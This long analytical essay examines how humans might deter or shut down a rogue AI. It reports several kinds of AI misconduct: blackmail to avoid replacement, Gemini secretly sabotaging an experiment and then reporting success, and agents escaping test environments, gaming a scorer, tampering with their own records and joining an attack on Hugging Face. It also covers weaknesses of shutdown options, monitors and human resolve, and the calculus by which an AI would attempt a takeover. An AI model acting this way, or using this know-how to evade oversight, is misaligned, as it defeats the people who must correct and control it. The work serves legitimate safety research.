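Michael Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, has looked at how much damage such measures might do. His paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three responses to an AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He chose them because they might work globally and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and any attempt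 to deter or persuade the AI.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that produces high voltages in wires on the ground and can ruin the electronics attached to them. Only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each explosion would get a strong pulse, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Many computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. Nobody can be sure how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The pulses could also cripple the power grid, which humans would need to keep fighting the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

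The United States could also try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Routing.** The large backbone networks could stop announcing the routes that data should take. The government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The government could disable the 13 root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
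- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but an AI might find other routes through private networks and satellites.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Humans would have to remove it by other means, without using the internet to organise, while financial systems, public safety and traffic control suffered.

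The last option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply on computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This second tool could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But if humans restricted the tool enough to keep control of it, it might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

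He concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has already spread globally. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that they can respond locally with less damage, and that they focus on preventing one.

A misaligned AI that read this paper would learn that the most destructive measures make sense only against a threat to the survival of the government or humanity, and it might hope to escape them by appearing less dangerous. If it had thought a decisive shutdown was just over 50% likely, a small drop in that estimate would be enough to make it attempt a takeover.

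Still, most of Vermeer's doubts rest on public facts, such as the number of submarine cables, which a capable AI could compile. Keeping the paper secret would have hidden little from such an AI and made it harder for governments to learn about the problems and fix them. The paper also tells an AI almost nothing about local measures, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better when humans can identify specific targets. And an organisation that publishes unfavourable findings about human defences gives an AI more reason to believe any favourable findings it publishes later.

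### An exercise with an unknown attacker

Officials would also have to work out that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the American president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

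At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

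In the first half, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because they could hardly do both, they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever had attacked, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

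In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they didn't know which would work. They doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, and wanted to know how badly their emergency measures would hurt society. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

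The exercise's designers decided in advance that identifying the attacker would take a week, so it did not measure how long uncertainty about the attacker would delay a response. But it suggests how such a delay could arise. Officials who thought China, terrorists and an AI were equally likely to be responsible would put π at one-third. By the formula above, they would order a shutdown if K was 8 but not if it was 20. An AI could therefore gain time by making its attack look like the work of a government. Humans could prevent this delay by preparing measures mild enough to use before they know who attacked them.

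Participants in the game seemed willing to accept a lot of disruption, and said the prospect of further attacks would make them more aggressive. This is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave, since nobody suffers from a decision made in a game.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

An AI may doubt a government's promise to act, because a government can make one without intending to keep it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make such a promise credible. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break it, for example because voters would punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops.

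Tying hands changes what leaders will want to do when the time comes. Suppose officials would lose 20 by ordering a shutdown and expect to gain only 12 from it. That is a net loss of 8, so they would rather not order it. If a law makes them lose 10 for failing to act, perhaps by removing them from office, they will order the shutdown because refusing is now worse. They lose nothing from the penalty if no AI ever makes an attempt.

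Sinking costs works by showing an AI how much a government cares about keeping control. Suppose deterring an attempt is worth 40 to a government that cares a great deal and 15 to one that cares less. Only the first would spend 20 on a signal. If the signal cost 5, both would send it, and the AI could not tell them apart. For similar reasons, leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledges that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

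Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but also run a greater risk of war. A government that has tied its hands and still fails to deter an AI may have to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Measures that humans might take against AI can combine both effects:

| Measure | What humans pay beforehand | How it affects the later decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law requiring officials to order a shutdown in certain conditions | Little, apart from the political effort | Officials who refuse face a penalty |
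| A drill that takes data centres offline | Lost business during the drill | Officials know how to act and have fewer excuses for delay |
| Backup systems for power, hospitals and banks | The price of building and maintaining them | A shutdown does less damage |

A law that penalizes officials for refusing to order a shutdown is weaker when the opponent is an AI, because if the AI takes control, there may be no voters or courts left to punish them. In the example, humans keep control only 40% of the time without a shutdown, so officials who refuse to order one expect to lose just 4 from the penalty. They would therefore still refuse, and the penalty would have to exceed 20 to change their decision. An AI might also expect the legislature to suspend the law once a shutdown began to look painful.

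*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two kinds of signal to Fearon's list. One is "installment costs," which are payments that continue into the future. For example, Quek estimates that the United States spends about $260 million a year to maintain a nuclear base in Europe. Manual controls on a power grid would also require paying trained staff year after year. Governments can stop paying, so an AI that saw the budget shrinking might conclude that their resolve was fading.

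"Reducible costs" are costs that someone pays in advance but can partly recover by carrying out a threat. An AI company could pay into a fund that would compensate it for its losses if it shut down its own systems in an emergency. Paying into the fund would show resolve and make the company more willing to shut the systems down.

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a threat more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Quek tested signals between states, so the results may not apply to an AI. But they suggest that a drill that took data centres offline for a day would convince an observer much more than an afternoon's discussion of a shutdown plan.

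There is also some evidence that commitments deter better than expensive displays. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) studied nuclear weapons that states stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. They found that a formal alliance with a nuclear power helped deter attacks, but that stationing weapons on the ally's territory did not make the commitment more credible. This is a comparison of historical cases rather than an experiment, so the result may be skewed if nuclear powers sent weapons to the allies in most danger.

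Backup systems would be useful even if they signalled nothing, because they reduce K. Governments may also build them for other reasons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient in order to deter conflict with rival states. An AI would learn less about human resolve from spending meant to deter rivals. But if the spending also made a shutdown less painful, the AI should still expect humans to be more willing to order one.

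### Automatic responses

Humans can remove doubt about whether they would act by arranging for a machine to act for them, as the Soviets do in *Dr. Strangelove*. Suppose a switch cuts the power whenever a monitor raises an alarm, and the monitor detects 90% of attempts in time. The AI's chance of success is then 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.24, well below its threshold, compared with 0.44 when officials were only 40% likely to give the order.

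The danger of an automatic response is a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had apparently set off the satellites' sensors. An automatic response might have started a nuclear war.

A monitor with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day has about a 31% chance of at least one in a year. If real attempts happen once a century, there will be about 40 false alarms for every real attempt the monitor catches. The better the switch deters AIs, the rarer real attempts become, so a larger share of alarms will be false. After several needless shutdowns, people might disconnect the switch. An AI could set off false alarms on purpose to make this happen. Frequent mistakes would also give cooperative AIs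 a reason to fear humans, which could provoke them.

Humans could require two separate monitors to agree. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Both will detect 81% of real attempts, which leaves the AI with a chance of success of about 0.28, still low enough to deter it. But monitors that use similar software may make the same mistakes, so the second would add much less protection.

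Automatic responses can also start small. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises AI developers to prepare containment measures that are both rapid and flexible. Officials can adapt to circumstances but take longer than a machine, which may not be flexible. A data centre could therefore cut its outside connections for an hour whenever a monitor raised an alarm, to give officials time to decide whether to do more. A false alarm would then do little damage, and the AI could not spread while officials were deciding.

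Another option is a shutdown that goes ahead unless officials cancel it. Hesitation would then lead to a shutdown instead of delaying it. But the AI would have a strong reason to persuade or deceive those officials into cancelling.

### A humanity that does not decide as one

Many governments, companies and engineers would each have to decide whether to act on a shutdown, though so far we have treated humans as a single decision-maker. This division weakens collective resolve when a defence needs all of them to act. Suppose an AI runs in five countries and can survive in any one that fails to shut it down. If each country is 80% likely to act, and they decide independently, all five will act only 33% of the time. The AI then expects a 0.47 chance of success and makes an attempt, even though each country by itself is quite resolute.

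The opposite happens if any one of them can act for everyone. Suppose three governments can each carry out the shutdown alone, and each is 40% likely to do it. If they decide independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one will act, which lowers the AI's chance to about 0.29. In practice, their decisions would not be independent. Governments might copy the first one to act, or each might wait for another to take the blame.

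Vermeer's options differ in how many parties must take part. One nuclear power could set off an electromagnetic pulse by itself, while stopping internet routing would require nearly all the backbone networks to cooperate. Letting many people start a shutdown makes hesitation less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to start one by mistake.

An AI may also expect some people to take its side. It could offer them money or power, threaten them, or convince them that it deserved its freedom. A government might protect it to gain an advantage over a rival. The AI would not need many supporters if one technician could restore power to a data centre or warn it of a shutdown. Companies could reduce this danger by requiring several people to agree before anyone restarts a system, while letting any one of them switch it off alone.

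Disagreement about how to respond could help an AI even if no humans supported it. In two of the RAND sessions, participants discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy machines that humans needed. Smith and colleagues report that participants did not reach a consensus in either session.

### What humans did in 2026

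In 2026, OpenAI twice interrupted work on its most advanced models, which gives an AI some evidence about human resolve. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company paused advanced training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that an unreleased model had escaped its restricted test environment.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* attributes the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report, instead links the pause to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It adds that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and that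 the company expected to need more as the technology developed.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found some, and the company fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, the company also blocked internet access while training its most advanced models. On 23 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

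These pauses resemble sunk costs, because a company in a race can't recover lost time. They show that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work when its AI systems misbehave. But 11 days is a short time, and OpenAI also had its reputation to protect. An AI can't infer from the pauses that humans would switch off systems that hospitals and banks depend on, because that would hurt far more people than stopping a training run.

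Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days after their call, in September, US President Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as part of US competition with China. She also describes Congress as divided and expects no major AI safety law or global cooperation before a serious incident.

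Trump had not changed his position by November. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" and said he would oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. He also said people had to be very careful managing its bad elements. Four days earlier, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration that includes a framework for protecting critical infrastructure.

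An AI might find that the different parts of this record cancel out. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 40% chance that humans are resolute enough to order a costly shutdown. It also thinks that resolute humans would have paused training with probability 0.9, and irresolute ones with probability 0.6. After the pauses, it should put the chance that humans are resolute at

(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5,

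which is just enough to deter it. Now suppose it thinks a president would refuse a slowdown with probability 0.3 if humans were resolute and 0.6 if they were not. Trump's refusal then lowers its estimate to one-third, and it makes an attempt.

However, a president who wants to win a race against China and considers the danger of AI exaggerated may refuse to slow development but still order drastic measures after an AI has killed people. The participants in the RAND exercise were discussing how to respond to an attack that had already caused deaths. Human resolve may therefore depend on how visible the harm is. An AI that took control gradually, without a shocking event, might meet less resistance than one that began with an open attack.

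### Why humans can show resolve safely

Humans could hardly have kept this record from an AI. Presidents speak to voters and foreign leaders, and companies must answer to customers and regulators. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported Trump's Shenzhen speech in Hungarian the same day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A few engineers can keep a monitor's settings secret, but citizens debating a shutdown law or a budget for backup systems will leave a public record.

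Strong resolve, unlike a fragile defence, also remains just as effective when an AI knows about it. If the AI learns that officials are certain to order a shutdown, its chance of resisting it successfully is still 0.2. It may prepare by hiding copies of itself, but it would have a reason to do that as soon as it knew a shutdown was possible.

Some details about how humans would act are still worth hiding. An AI that knew exactly what would trigger a shutdown could stop just short of it, and one that knew who had to give the order could try to deceive or bribe that person. A government could therefore announce that it will shut down any data centre where an AI resists human control, without revealing which signs it looks for or who makes the decision.

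Humans with weak resolve are in a worse position, because they are unlikely to be able to hide it and an AI that knows about it is more likely to act against them. They would do better to strengthen their resolve, for example by building backup systems that would make a shutdown easier to bear.

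## What AI systems can learn about human defences, and how they act on it

Resolve is hard to hide because so many people take part in showing it. A company has a better chance of hiding a technical detail, such as the pattern a traffic monitor is set to detect, but only if it can block every route by which an AI might learn it, including the five listed in the table.

| Route | How an AI might learn the monitor's pattern | How humans might prevent this |
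| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | Its training data included an engineer's published description | Remove the description before training |
| Search | It finds the description online | Restrict its access to the web |
| Access to company systems | It reads the monitor's code while working on another program | Keep the code on machines it cannot reach |
| Inference | It notices which transfers of data lead engineers to ask questions | Ask about some harmless transfers too |
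| Building the defence | It wrote the monitor | Give the work to people or to a different AI |

Companies will find it harder to restrict what AI agents can read as they hand them more work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put AI models in simulated workplaces to look for harmful behaviour. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project. It read its colleagues' messages and learned that a manager had overruled its objections to an experiment and limited what it could post.

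Companies also have reasons to let AI systems work on the defences. In September 2026, OpenAI had its agents search its research environments for ways to escape, and the agents found weaknesses before the company knew about them.

### Removing facts from training data

Developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject by leaving it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious biological words, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Even a more careful version, in which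 a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents, used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one on tests of the dangerous topics, but about the same on unrelated subjects. On one kind of dangerous-topic test, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on the kind of text it had removed. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

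But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models did well when they could read a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this. However, no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and showed it the abstracts.

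A model that had never read about a traffic monitor in training might still understand a description of it that it found online or in a company's files. Filtering training data therefore protects a secret only while humans also control what the AI can search and open. A company could give an AI the details of a defence only when a task required them, then end the session. Reading a document does not change a model's parameters, so a fresh copy would not know what the first had read unless the first had left notes or the company later trained on records of the session.

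O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, developers might be able to filter out the exact pattern that a monitor looks for. They would have much more trouble keeping a model from learning that humans monitor AI at all, because it could infer this from many news stories, research papers and novels.

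Humans might also try to mislead a model by training it on false information about their defences. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar, adding rewritten, inaccurate versions of the biology papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often left the models with more knowledge. The result surprised them because Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with invented documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones after further training had shown them which sources were right. An AI that found some of a company's published claims to be false might therefore learn to discount the rest.

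### Working out what is missing

An AI may also infer a fact that humans have removed from its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No document said that City 50337 was Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model consistently did better than chance on questions about the place's country and food, with none of the examples in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In another task, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

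The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn something complicated. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now several generations old, so current models may be able to infer more.

Models can also learn from the way developers train them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites a finding that models can describe the behaviour developers are training them to show, even if nobody has described it to them. An AI that had often lost reward for certain actions might similarly work out what its developers check for. Training a model against a defence could therefore reveal part of that defence, even if developers had removed every document about it.

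An AI can infer a hidden fact only from evidence that depends on that fact. A few distances are enough to locate Paris because the earth has a fixed shape. If engineers choose a new traffic pattern at random every morning, nothing written last year can hint at today's pattern. An AI would have to learn the pattern from the monitor, the engineers or events that day.

### Planning as if the AI will know every move

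An AI could learn about human defences in many ways, so it may be safest to plan as if a future AI will know everything humans have done to prepare for it. Humans are making these preparations before the AI exists, and it could study the records later. People who disagree with a plan or stand to gain from its failure might also reveal it. Planning on this assumption extends Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known, to a whole strategy. The strategy can still use secret keys. For example, an AI chip could stop after a certain number of calculations until someone entered a secret code. The AI could know exactly how the chip worked and still lack the code.

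The assumption is too pessimistic as a prediction. General plans tend to leak, because many people have to know them and they stay the same for years. A government could hardly prepare its hospitals for an internet shutdown without telling them. But only a few people need to know a key, a guard's position or the date of an inspection, and they can change it if they suspect a leak.

Even a defence that will probably leak can be worth having. In the earlier example, a visible defence limited the AI's chance of success to 0.35, and a hidden monitor reduced it to 0.14. If the monitor stops nothing once the AI knows about it, and the AI learns about it with probability ℓ, its chance of success is on average

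0.14(1 − ℓ) + 0.35ℓ = 0.14 + 0.21ℓ.

With a 90% chance of a leak, this is about 0.33, still slightly better than having no monitor.

The danger is that humans will rely on the secret defence and neglect everything else. Suppose they save money on the visible defence, and that defence alone would give the AI a 0.6 chance of success. If ℓ is the probability that the secret leaks, the AI's average chance is then 0.24 + 0.36ℓ, which is worse for humans than the strong visible defence alone if ℓ is more than about 31%. Assuming that an AI knows everything is therefore a good way to decide how strong the visible defences should be, but it doesn't justify giving up hidden ones.

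### How a model behaved when it called a situation real

Hiding or showing defences affects an AI's behaviour only if the AI acts on what it believes about them. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). In its main scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company would replace it that afternoon, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left blackmailing the executive as the only apparent way to prevent the replacement.

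Most of the 16 models in the study used blackmail at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 86% of runs when it faced replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, it said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in real use 21.4% of the time, and did not commit to either in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it said were real use, compared with 6.5% of those it said were evaluations.

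The model appears to behave better because it expects humans to be watching, but there are at least two other explanations. It might have taken the idea of an evaluation as a sign to behave well, without considering whether blackmail would succeed. Or some third factor could have caused both the good behaviour and the remark. For example, in the runs where the model paid most attention to how contrived the story was, it might also have taken the executive's plan least seriously. The researchers did not assign the model its belief, so they could not rule this out.

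Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not show what it believes. The company suggests that models may assume a scenario is real unless they are prompted to consider whether it is. The figures fit this idea fairly well. Even if Claude had blackmailed the executive in every run where it did not commit to an answer, its overall blackmail rate would have been only about 30%, far below the usual 86% or 96%. Raising the possibility of an evaluation seems to have changed its behaviour a great deal.

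A more recent measurement shows no such pattern. In the fictional research project, Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, while no model from another company did so in more than two. Suspicion did not stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from secretly sabotaging the experiment, which it did in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show a difference, and a model may suspect an evaluation without saying so.

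### Telling deterrence from obedience to cues

An AI that refrains from misbehaving may be deterred by the risk of being caught, or it may just be responding to a cue that people expect good behaviour. The difference matters to humans deciding whether to advertise a monitor. If the AI is weighing that risk, the monitor has to be effective and the AI has to believe that it is. If the AI is following cues, a polite reminder might work as well as a monitor, but only in situations where the AI receives one.

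An experiment could separate the two by telling a model how likely reviewers are to read an email and stop the blackmail. Suppose the model believes the stated figure, and the blackmail works whenever reviewers don't read the email. A model with an attempt threshold of 40%, meaning it attempts blackmail only if its chance of success is higher than that, will go ahead as long as the chance of a review is below 60%.

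| Stated chance of a review | AI that weighs its chances | AI that behaves well whenever anyone mentions reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Blackmails | Behaves well |
| 50% | Blackmails | Behaves well |
| 70% | Behaves well | Behaves well |

The researchers could also vary the penalty. With the earlier penalty of −100, the first AI's threshold would be 0.7, and it would hold back once the chance of a review reached 30%. The second AI would not change its behaviour. An AI that did not want to blackmail anyone would behave well throughout, even if nobody mentioned reviewers.

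Models in Anthropic's study responded to cues. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 instructions that included not using personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, although the instructions didn't make blackmail less likely to succeed. In another scenario, the model leaked secret documents to a rival company 84% of the time when its assigned goal was to protect individual autonomy, but 2% of the time when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* mentions a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the models' efforts at self-preservation depended on a single line of their instructions.

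Models also seem to consider what might go wrong. In an early demonstration for the same study, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five possible responses to its replacement, with arguments for and against each. It noted that blackmail could backfire and would leave evidence, but chose it anyway. This resembles the calculation that deterrence depends on, but it doesn't prove that the model would have chosen differently if it had thought the risk was greater.

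Gemini's sabotage of the research project gives somewhat stronger evidence. Gemini objected to an experiment that would have removed some of a model's ability to report on its own internal states. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, its colleagues would notice and probably restart it. It therefore made a hidden change so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that everything had gone well. When the manager later asked directly whether anyone had made changes that were missing from the summary, Gemini admitted what it had done and explained that her questions had left it "no room to lie by omission".

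Gemini's belief that humans would undo an open refusal led it to sabotage the experiment in secret instead of cooperating. A defence that blocks one course of action can push an AI towards another, so humans also have to consider what else it could do. The manager's questions seem to have worked better, perhaps because Gemini would have had to tell an outright lie. However, Lynch and colleagues chose this run because it was a clear case of sabotage, and they had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. Ten of the other 11 models never sabotaged the experiment in secret, and many of those that interfered with it told the team what they had done.

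### Agents that believed in a check nobody had built

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how AI systems acted on beliefs about a defence in a real event rather than a fictional scenario. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what OpenAI's agents did during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a known weakness and bring back data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

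OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required proof without solving their tasks.

The agents could have handed in these answers and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would examine the record of each agent's work and disqualify any that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up this check. Many of the agents held back from the easiest form of cheating because a published description had led them to believe in a defence that did not exist.

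The agents began large joint projects to mislead or tamper with the scorer instead of going back to honest work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found that the agents had made small changes to their own records, in about 7% of those it evaluated.

This is an example of the probing that an undecided AI has reason to do. An agent with an impossible task got no reward for honest work. If it also got none when caught, its attempt threshold was zero, and no imperfect check could deter it. OpenAI might have achieved more by giving agents credit for reporting that a task was impossible, since cooperation would then have been rewarded.

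Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. This kind of cooperation makes deterrence harder, because a threat to punish the copy that breaks a rule will do little to restrain an AI that cares more about the group's success than its own. But the agents took the supposed check seriously enough to warn newcomers against actions they thought would lead to disqualification.

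METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The agents were also trying to pass a test and may have had no goal beyond passing it. Their behaviour still shows that AI systems will investigate how humans judge them and act on what they conclude, even when those conclusions are wrong.

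### Whether writing about AI conflict changes what AI systems want

Stenseke worries that an AI might use published work on control or find it threatening. Such writing could also affect an AI's goals. Language models learn to continue text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model might learn from this text that AIs are supposed to behave this way, and do the same.

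Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text. One learned from ordinary text. For the second, the researchers left out 9.3% of the main training data to remove most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

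The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 situations, such as deciding whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. They had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of these situations, and used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't match. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

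| Training text | Situations that matched the invented documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI in the training data seemed to make the models' choices worse. But removing it helped less than adding examples of good behaviour, many of which described an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. If these results hold for larger models, people don't need to avoid writing about AI conflict to protect the goals of future AI systems, because developers could do more by adding such examples.

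The differences partly survived the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But adding the bad examples closer to the end of the first stage of training caused lasting harm.

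These were small models that chose between two written answers. They may have been predicting what an AI assistant would do, without having goals that would guide them through a long plan. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

If training text affects goals, it could matter as much as a defence. Suppose that, in the running example, the text reduces the value the AI places on a successful takeover from 100 to 60. The AI's threshold then rises from 0.4 to 40/60, or about 0.67, so it cooperates even if it knows that human defences are weak.

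Tice and colleagues would still filter some writing about defences, because detailed discussions of how humans monitor a model's reasoning could help the model tell when its reasoning is being monitored. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies. Developers could remove the details of a particular monitor and keep, or add, stories about AI systems that accept human oversight.

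Anthropic has found similar effects in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. Their harmlessness training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The researchers think that when a model had to act on its own in an unfamiliar situation, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

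The researchers then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI systems behaved well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This does not prove that stories about evil machines caused the problem, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it believes they did. In October 2026 the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented this explanation as proven.

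The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. Silicon Canals adds that the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate below 1%, and that later models' training data may have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose first stage of training ended before Anthropic published the test.

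The researchers also found that training a model on situations much like the test can make it misbehave less on the test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical problems worked just as well on the test, required far less data and seemed to improve its behaviour more widely.

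A test for misalignment is a defence, and it becomes less reliable if a model can learn to recognise it. Developers could publish their test results but keep some of the scenarios out of public documents and training data. They would also need to write new scenarios regularly, since a model might infer what the hidden ones are like from the published ones.
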